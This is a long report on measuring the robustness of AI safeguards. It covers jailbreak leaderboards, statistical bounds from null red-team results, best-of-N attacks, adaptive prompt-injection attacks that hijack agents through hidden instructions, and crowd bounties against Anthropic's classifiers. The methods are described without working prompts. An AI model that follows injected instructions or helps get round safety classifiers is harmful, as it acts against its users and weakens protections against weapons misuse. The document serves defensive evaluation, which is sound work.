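| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
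| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

The averages in the last column are the cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and may not care whether any others are variations on it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first universal jailbreak in a given area. In areas where they had found one, the estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

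For the two models that didn't break, they report that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 to find, if one exists. They derive this with a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*. If a fraction q of all possible attacks worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and seeing every one fail would be (1 − q)^1000, which drops to 5% when q is about 0.003. So after 1,000 failures we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 attacks in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does. The $14,200 is the estimated cost of trying that many.

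This bound applies only to average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay less. It is the same in every case where the search found nothing, regardless of the model, so developers can't use it to judge whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covers only attackers who draw at random from this collection. Even if the bound is right, $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that the novice in the 2025 safety case might have, so the expense alone wouldn't stop that person.

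The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. An attacker without it would have to build or obtain an equivalent, and Timm and colleagues accept that the figures then show relative difficulty but not an actual price.

The expert's results are rare evidence of how much skill affects a null result. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-picked attacks were universal jailbreaks, against 6% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 46% against 2%. The models and the available techniques were the same, so the 12-fold and 26-fold differences come from knowing what to combine. A real red team wouldn't choose at random, but gaps this large make it seem quite possible that a developer's estimate of attackers' speed could be off by a factor of three or even ten. However, the expert mostly did better in the areas where random search was already succeeding. Timm and colleagues interpret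 this as expertise improving attacks on known weak points, not uncovering different ones.

The automated grading may have missed some successes. In a sample of 600 responses that people also checked, it missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of biology successes at random, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed. That could partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. It can't fully explain this, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached 75%. The evidence is more reassuring for the strongest models, since human checkers ultimately found no jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

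The most important attacks that Timm and colleagues left out are those that adapt to the target's responses. They excluded these because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, for which the leaderboard has only a lower bound.

### What a jailbroken model still gives the attacker

A jailbreak is only as useful to an attacker as the answers it produces. Some attacks are so convoluted that the model struggles to answer the actual question, an effect known as the *jailbreak tax*. If this effect were large, a developer could count it as extra protection, and the hours needed to find a jailbreak would matter less.

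In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five of Anthropic's Claude models lose when jailbroken. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, and applied them to five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%.

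In the invented example, the unprotected AI saves an attacker 30 weeks. If that saving shrank in proportion to the test scores (a crude assumption), the tax on Haiku 4.5 would delay the attacker by about ten weeks and the tax on Opus 4.6 by about two. A developer that measured the effect on the small model and assumed it was the same for the large one would overestimate the delay by about eight weeks. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the tax in safety cases for the most capable models.

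The UK AI Security Institute reports that the universal jailbreaks its testers found gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. FAR.AI didn't check accuracy, so its costs are for getting answers that are specific and relevant but not necessarily correct.

The tax may still matter. Zhu and colleagues studied a single family of models, and most of their 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Attacks that still do might be more convoluted and reduce the model's performance more, although the strongest one in the collection, which adapts to its target, reduced the score of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Scores also fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average when a version of Opus 4.6 without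 refusal training worked through a longer task as an agent. A serious misuse project probably looks more like that task than like a multiple-choice test, so the 7.7% may understate how much performance an attacker loses.

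## A few testers against many users: estimating what was missed

FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model in its leaderboard. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Most of those queries are presumably innocent, but users as a group can still make far more attempts at misuse than any red team. If a failure happens once in a million attempts, a team that makes 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it, while users who make 10 million attempts should expect to see it about ten times.

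### What a clean record rules out

Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three to 1,000 failed attacks, but it puts an upper bound on the success rate q after any number n of independent failures. To get the 95% bound, set (1 − q)^n, the chance that all n fail, equal to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.03%. If users then make 10 million attempts at that rate, about 3,000 will succeed. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the testers can't tell from 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to about one success in the users' 10 million attempts, they would need 30 million failures in a row, or three for every user attempt. A team much smaller than the user base therefore can't rule out rare successes by counting its own failed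 attempts.

Even 3/n is optimistic if the attempts resemble each other. When a tester sends one jailbreak with 10,000 small changes of wording and it fails for the same reason each time, the result is closer to one failure than to 10,000. When Timm and colleagues count successful attacks, they discount those that combine the same techniques, so a set of attacks with identical techniques counts as one. If a similar discount reduced 10,000 failures to 300 effective ones, the bound would rise to 1%, and 10 million attempts could include 100,000 successes.

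The bigger problem is that q describes the testers' attacks, and users may attack differently. Suppose the testers' method never works on a model, but one user attempt in 100 uses another method that works 1% of the time. Ten million user attempts would then include about 1,000 successes, and the testers would not discover this however often they repeated their own method. Success rates can differ a lot even with the same tools, as the gap between FAR.AI's expert and its random search showed.

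### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike, although some come much closer to success than others. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a refusal 999 times might get a harmful answer the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A developer can measure it by sampling many answers to the same query. Calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence takes less compute, and most of their experiments do this instead.

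Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will tend to include worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the scores behave as the theory predicts for a wide class of distributions, the highest score among n queries rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

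Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
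| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |
| 10 million | About 1 in 6 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast for a deployment of 10 million queries is that one of them will get an unacceptable answer about one time in six. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the exponent fell by a fifth at each step instead of a third, the last row would be roughly 1 in 40.

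To test the method, Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a model generate 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error.

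Underestimates are the dangerous mistakes because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 also reduced the average error in forecasts of the worst query in 10,000, from 2.15 orders of magnitude to 1.29.

Those results are for the probability of one exact sentence, but an attacker would accept any wording that contained the right information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. Their predictions of the worst query's probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that more testing is needed,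 but it would be a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between two automated attackers, one that could generate many queries and one that could generate fewer but better queries on the same budget. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that won more often overall. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the choice was correct 79% of the time.

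All of these tests took the small sample and the large one from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's responses, or any other change in the kinds of queries people send. They suggest that developers could get realistic queries from past traffic or a small public trial, but neither would include jailbreaks invented later. Their largest "deployment" was also at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating billions of queries. So the method can partly make up for a red team's small size, but not for a narrow range of ideas.

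Measuring small probabilities now takes fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a technique that alters the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the alteration. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling would take about 10,000 tries on average to produce one harmful answer. But the technique works on one query at a time, and someone still has to think of the query.

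*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst-case risk is easier to forecast. During training, a random split of the tasks gives a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. A random split makes the two sets alike, so this approach doesn't account for users who behave differently from testers either.

### Repeating one request thousands of times

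An attacker may want the answer to only one question and keep asking until the model gives it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this works by automatically generating variations of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once, without variations. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with 100 varied attempts at each, and on 78% with 10,000.

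The success rate followed a fairly regular curve. If ASR is the share of requests that the attack has broken after N attempts, then approximately

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. This is a *power law*. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate after up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. For models that ended up with high success rates, the forecasts were consistently too low.

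The regularity was surprising, because no single request behaves this way. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability q, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − q)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the curve as an average over requests that differ widely in difficulty. Suppose three requests succeed on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the easiest, and has a 63% chance of having broken the middle one and a 10% chance of having broken the hardest. Progress slows because the requests still unbroken are mostly the hard ones. The average follows a power law only if the set includes enough very hard requests, and for one of the models examined, Llama 3 8B, it did not follow one.

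The curve therefore depends partly on which requests are on the list. A team that filled its list with easy requests would see the success rate approach 100% quickly, but would learn little about how long the hardest request would take to succeed.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a forecast on this explanation. They used 100 attempts per request to estimate how difficulty varies across the whole set, then used that estimate to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. In tests with three attack methods on two models, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. The error was 12.04 points for a simple method that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, and so treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

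In their preferred formula, the share of requests still unbroken is multiplied by (n/N)^α when the number of attempts rises from n to N, with α estimated from the data. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000.

They also found that the best attack for one attempt is not always the best for many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. A red team that compares methods on one try each could therefore discard the one a patient attacker would prefer.

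A later test suggests that the power law itself was wrong. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on small open-weight models and found that the exponent, which is constant in a power law, kept rising, from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. If the same is true of larger models, a developer who fits a power law to early results will underestimate how many requests eventually succeed.

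Biroli proposed a different curve, with five parameters, and compared it with two other ways of extrapolating from 100 attempts to 10,000. Depending on how strictly the answers were graded, the new curve's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was off by up to a factor of 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and the power law by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

These numbers have several limitations. People checked a sample of answers and judged that only 14% of those flagged by the main automated grader were harmful, although with a stricter grader that was right 79% of the time, the new curve still did best. Biroli didn't test any frontier models. The curve describes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to attackers that learn from each refusal.

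### Comparing two teams' finds

A developer can't use any of these forecasts to estimate how many kinds of attack its team failed to think of. A second team can help, using a technique called *capture-recapture*. It comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same program.

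Suppose team A finds 20 flaws in a model and team B, working independently, finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. B has found half of A's flaws. If A's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, B has found about half of everything, so there are about 30 in all. In general,

estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

The two teams know of 25 different flaws between them, which leaves an estimated 5 that neither has seen.

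The same data give rough values for the two quantities that determine how informative a null result is. A found 10 of B's 15 flaws, so A's chance of finding a given flaw (r) is about 67%. A missed an estimated 10 flaws, and B found 5 of them. If real attackers resemble team B, their chance of finding a flaw that A missed (a) is about 50%. A developer has few other ways to estimate this chance before release.

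They also depend on the teams working independently. Suppose the model has 60 flaws, but both teams learned the same public techniques, which can find only 30 of them. The teams still find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, so the formula still gives 30. Both teams have now missed 35 flaws instead of 5, but the data are the same in either case.

Large differences in how hard flaws are to find cause a similar error, even when the teams don't share methods. Suppose 10 flaws are so obvious that every team finds them, and 90 are so obscure that each team has a 10% chance of finding any one of them. Each team will find about 19 flaws, and they will have about 11 in common. The formula gives a total of about 33, of which the teams have found 27. A developer would think that about 6 flaws remained, when about 73 did.

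The estimate can also be too high. If team A concentrates on biology and team B on cyberattacks, they will find few of the same flaws, so the formula will overestimate how many remain undiscovered. With 2 in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 150. Hiring testers from varied backgrounds, as developers are usually advised to do, improves the search but also inflates the estimate, though an overestimate at least errs on the side of caution.

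The estimate also depends on when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. If the developer sorts them into a few broad families, the teams will appear to have found almost all the same flaws, but if it counts each wording separately, they may have none in common. A developer could get a reassuringly low estimate of missed flaws by choosing broad families, so it should fix the categories before it sees the results.

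### The chance that the next success is something new

With only one team, a developer can look at how often the same kinds of successful attack recur. Suppose the testers have 200 successful attacks, and 12 of them are the only example of their kind. An attack picked at random from the 200 then has a 12 in 200 chance of being of a different kind from all the other 199. The next successful attack compares with the previous 200 in much the same way, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. This is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

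Marcel Böhme brought the estimate into software testing with *STADS* (2018), which treats the search for bugs like an ecologist's search for new species. He mainly applied it to fuzzing, where one program feeds another a stream of random inputs and the tester has to decide when it is safe to stop.

The estimate also works for a campaign that finds no errors. If testers sort a program's ordinary responses into kinds, an error would be a kind they hadn't seen. The chance that the next input produces anything new is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it produces an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. A red team that finds no failures can use this bound instead of the rule of three, provided it can sort the model's refusals and partial answers into sensible kinds.

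Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, proposed using the estimate to decide when to release software. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters with bugs, the estimated chance that the next one would be new averaged 29.3%, and the true chance averaged 27.7%. They call the estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. But after 25 encounters it was below the true chance 47% of the time, so a developer with only one sample should add an allowance for sampling error.

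They also explain that the estimate applies to users only if the data come from users. When a fuzzer produces the data, a bug is "common" if the fuzzer's random inputs often trigger it, which has little to do with how many people will run into it. Red teams have the same problem. If all the testers rely on the same few techniques, they will keep producing the same kinds of success, and the estimate will approach zero. That would be correct for those testers but could be far too low for everyone else.

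Public reports cause the opposite problem, because most people don't report a bug that someone else has already reported. If a bounty programme paid only the first person to report each jailbreak, nearly every jailbreak would appear just once, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

Like capture-recapture, the method can mislead when some flaws are much harder to find than others. A 6% chance that the next success will be of a new kind could come from one undiscovered kind of attack or from 6,000 kinds with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each. In the second case, another 200 successes would reveal about 12 new kinds and leave nearly 6,000 undiscovered. The estimate also ignores how harmful each kind is. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest weighting bugs by severity as future work. A developer worried about weapons would need that, since one rare kind of attack could matter more than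 all the others.

### How often different searchers find the same flaw

In two studies from 2017, computer security researchers measured how often a second party finds a software flaw that someone else already knows about. They wanted to know whether a government that keeps a flaw secret to use it for spying leaves everyone exposed to others who find it too.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a stockpile of over 200 *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Others had discovered about 5.7% of them after one year and 40% after 14 years, according to figures the news site CyberScoop quoted from the study. If the yearly rate had stayed at 5.7%, the total after 14 years would have been about 56%. One would expect such a slowdown if other people find the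 easy flaws early and the hard ones remain.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher overall rate, 12.7%, in a larger collection of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017 to 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only if the second discovery became public (The Intercept, 2017). RAND's figure would therefore leave out flaws that a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group also found and kept secret, which are the rediscoveries people worry about. With those included, the true rate could be well above 5.7%.

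The flaws also differed, since RAND's came from a private stockpile while the other study's had been disclosed. Flaws seem more likely to be found twice in popular products that many people are searching at once. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries happened within a month of the original disclosure, so many of the searches may have had a common trigger, such as newly released code or a new tool.

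Even low rates of rediscovery can add up to serious exposure. In the July 2017 version of their paper, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the US National Security Agency was using. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government had kept secret could account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

A low rate of rediscovery means that attackers are unlikely to find any particular flaw that a red team missed. It also means that patching the flaws the team found removes few of those that attackers would find. The overall risk depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a team has missed 50, and attackers have an independent 6% chance of finding each one within a year. The chance that they find at least one is then 95%. Flaws that a competent team missed may be harder to find than those in either dataset, which would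 lower this figure. But users share jailbreaks, and one may be enough to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Jailbreaks may also behave differently from software bugs, and both datasets end by 2017, before AI systems searched for flaws on a large scale. If many attackers search with the same few AI models, they will probably find the same flaws more often than people did, and a developer that searches with a similar model could find and fix many of those flaws first. But AI systems may uncover so many new flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one. Which effect is larger probably depends on how similar the attackers' models and methods are to the developer's.

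## How experts, crowds and automated attackers compare

The rediscovery studies measured how often two searchers find the same flaw. Tests of AI safeguards allow a more direct comparison, because several times one red team has found little or nothing and another has then broken the same target or a similar one. These cases give some idea of how reliable the first team's result was.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

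*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry, so that the agent does something its user never asked for. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

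The original tests typically replayed a fixed list of known attacks or ran a general-purpose automated attack on a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues used *adaptive* attackers, both human and automated, which change each attempt based on how the defence responded to earlier ones. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The rate reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks.

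For seven of the defences, they ran one fixed attack and one adaptive search program on the same 80 test cases, in which an attacker tries to hijack an agent doing office work. The results for two of the models they tested were:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
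| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed in all 80 tries on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. By the rule of three, that puts its success rate below about 4%, which may well be right for that particular attack. But the adaptive search, in which each attempt built on the last, succeeded in 75% of cases against the same undefended model. The median successful search took 58 attempts on GPT-5 Mini and 13 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few dozen adaptive attempts would therefore have changed the conclusion of testers who ran only the fixed attack.

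Nasr and colleagues point out that whoever proposes a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. Yet the people who proposed these 12 defences mostly reported that attacks failed. One likely reason is that they had little incentive to break their own work.

These results don't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads anything untrusted, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the test cases. Such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they gave their search program each filter's confidence score, which many real attackers couldn't see. This kind of inside information helps, but the attacks didn't always depend on it. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the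 time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full details.

PIGuard, the defence that held up best in the table, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. A developer would probably have to loosen such a filter before release, and the test results for the strict version wouldn't apply to the looser one.

### People and programs on the same tasks

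Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge, even though they weren't told the names of the models or that there might be defences. The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

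An appendix to the paper gives two reasons why it is hard to tell whether people are better attackers than programs. First, participants in an open contest range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script, so an average over all of them understates what a good attacker can do. Second, each attempt takes a person much longer than it takes a program, so a program may need far more attempts and still finish sooner.

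The average success rate of attacks in the contest can be a poor measure of a defence's strength. Participants produced 69 successful injections against the MELON defence, even though no more than 2.4% of submissions in that challenge succeeded against any of the models. In another challenge, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when Spotlighting protected the model, compared with 28.8% when it had no defence. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to hijack, but it seems more likely that the two versions of the challenge attracted different people, or the same people after some practice.

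The 100% and 69% figures also compare a crowd with a single run of a program. Nasr and colleagues counted the crowd as having broken a scenario within a given number of attempts if any one participant had done so. If 400 people make 50 attempts each, they make 20,000 in total, compared with the program's 800. Nasr and colleagues expect that the program would do much better with several independent runs, because its results vary a lot between runs. If each new run had a one-in-three chance of breaking each scenario that the first run missed, five more runs would bring the program from 69% to about 96%.

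The program seems to do quite well compared with individuals. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke about 75% of them, roughly two more than the program, and the program beat the other two participants. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the participants spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

The right figure for a developer to use depends on the adversary in its safety case. For a lone attacker, the results for individuals are relevant, and a program like this one might be a reasonable stand-in. If the adversary is all users together, with successful attacks spreading between them, the developer should use the crowd's 100%, because a program that matches a good individual can still fail in nearly a third of the scenarios that some member of a crowd would break.

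The program also seems to have been better at carrying out attacks than at inventing new ones. From a quick look at its attempts, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy, only ones already in the research literature or on the internet.

Automated attackers can also make a red team look better than it is, because they maximise whatever score the testers give them. One learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, and those scores did not measure the strength of the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

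### An invited crowd and a public one

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds of human testing of the same kind of safeguard, a pair of input and output classifiers. Invited participants found no universal jailbreak in the first round, a bounty, but one participant found one in the second, a public demonstration.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
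| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | 10 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | 8 questions on chemical weapons |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 | $10,000 and $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 1 universal jailbreak, 1 borderline case |

Two more participants in the demonstration got detailed answers to all eight questions, but with methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal.

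The bigger crowd's single success, where the smaller crowd had none, is very weak evidence that bigger crowds find more. The bigger crowd put in only about a quarter more hours. If people find universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a crowd that works for 3,000 hours will find none about 44% of the time. The two results could therefore easily occur if both crowds were equally good and both systems equally strong.

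The bounty's null result also doesn't rule out a low rate of success. By the rule of three, zero successes in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the public crowd would have found three or four universal jailbreaks. The bounty did show that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, and the demonstration's results are consistent with that.

In any case, the bounty participants and the public attacked different systems. Anthropic says the bounty prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The company then built a version that was similarly robust in automated tests. Its refusal rate on ordinary requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, and it added 23.7% to the computing cost. The public was probably attacking this less strict version. The public also faced fewer questions, on a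 narrower subject.

Some features of the demonstration also made the attackers' job easier than it would be in real life. Participants learned almost immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and update the classifiers in response.

The number of jailbreaks recorded also depends on how success is defined. The grading instructions in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) require an answer to cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list. A developer that raised this minimum would record fewer jailbreaks from the same attackers on the same model.

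A short test can mislead even when it includes hundreds of people, because the attackers may still be improving when it ends. In Anthropic's demonstration, nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. If successes had been equally likely at any point in the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Perhaps the participants were learning as they went, or the prize money had attracted better ones. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have had a second null result.

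Before the demonstration, Anthropic had also run 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against the redesigned system. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. These results are good evidence that the classifiers stop most attacks of those kinds, but it would have been hard to predict from them that someone would find a universal jailbreak within a week.

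The next generation of the system has had more kinds of testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, FAR.AI, and participants recruited with the help of the bounty platform HackerOne. These groups tested "various versions" of the system, so a result against one version doesn't necessarily apply to the one that Anthropic's customers use.

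### Two findings about GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026, two capable outside teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks from its fixed toolkit and found no universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked through long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, including finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking ability.

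OpenAI emphasises that the institute had information real attackers don't have. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy that model enforces, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider who learns only that the system has blocked a request would presumably need much longer, which is a good reason not to treat the time the institute took as an estimate of the time attackers would need.

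Testers' special access offers only limited reassurance about outsiders, because a jailbreak that works for a tester should also work for someone without that access who sends the same thing. An outsider only needs to stumble on it or get it from someone else. OpenAI says it has worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects that more testing would turn up similar ones.

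Four private red-teaming organisations also tested OpenAI's safeguards for over a month, with a similar inside view, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. Many of these testers had worked on earlier OpenAI models and could reuse what they had learned, which gave them an advantage over attackers starting from nothing.

OpenAI's own automated search also found a universal jailbreak. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. The attack's success rate was 10.0% with the safeguards on and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. Because the 0% is for one attack that OpenAI already knew about, the institute's results are better evidence of what remained to be found.

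There are several possible reasons why FAR.AI found nothing:

- Its toolkit didn't adapt to the model's responses, whereas the institute's testers could revise an attack as often as they liked.
- It used only ordinary access.
- It left some attacks out on purpose, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges.
- The institute tested over several rounds while OpenAI was still changing the safeguards, so the two teams may have attacked different versions.
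- The institute may have used a different standard for what counts as a universal jailbreak.

The contrast shows that FAR.AI's result is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol has no universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI says the same. If the institute is right that more exist, the toolkit had a low chance of finding them. The result does indicate that an attacker who copies and combines public techniques without adapting them would probably fail against Sol and succeed against Grok 4.5.

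This doesn't show that the institute's testers are more skilled than FAR.AI's, because the two teams also differed in access, method and time. To isolate the effect of access, the institute could give some of its testers only an ordinary account and compare the hours they need with the hours needed by colleagues who have privileged access. Developers could then use hours of privileged testing to estimate how long a real attack would take, which they can only guess at now.

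The institute had already jailbroken the previous model, GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many turns. A team that has succeeded against several strong models in a row probably has a high chance of finding any jailbreak that exists. If the institute gets the same access to a future model and fails to break it, that null result will be much stronger evidence than FAR.AI's.

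Summaries for policymakers tend to leave out these distinctions. The executive summary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, says that developers are distributing models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that "can be consistently circumvented". Whether the strongest safeguards can be consistently circumvented depends a great deal on who is trying and what they know.

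### Attackers that developers train

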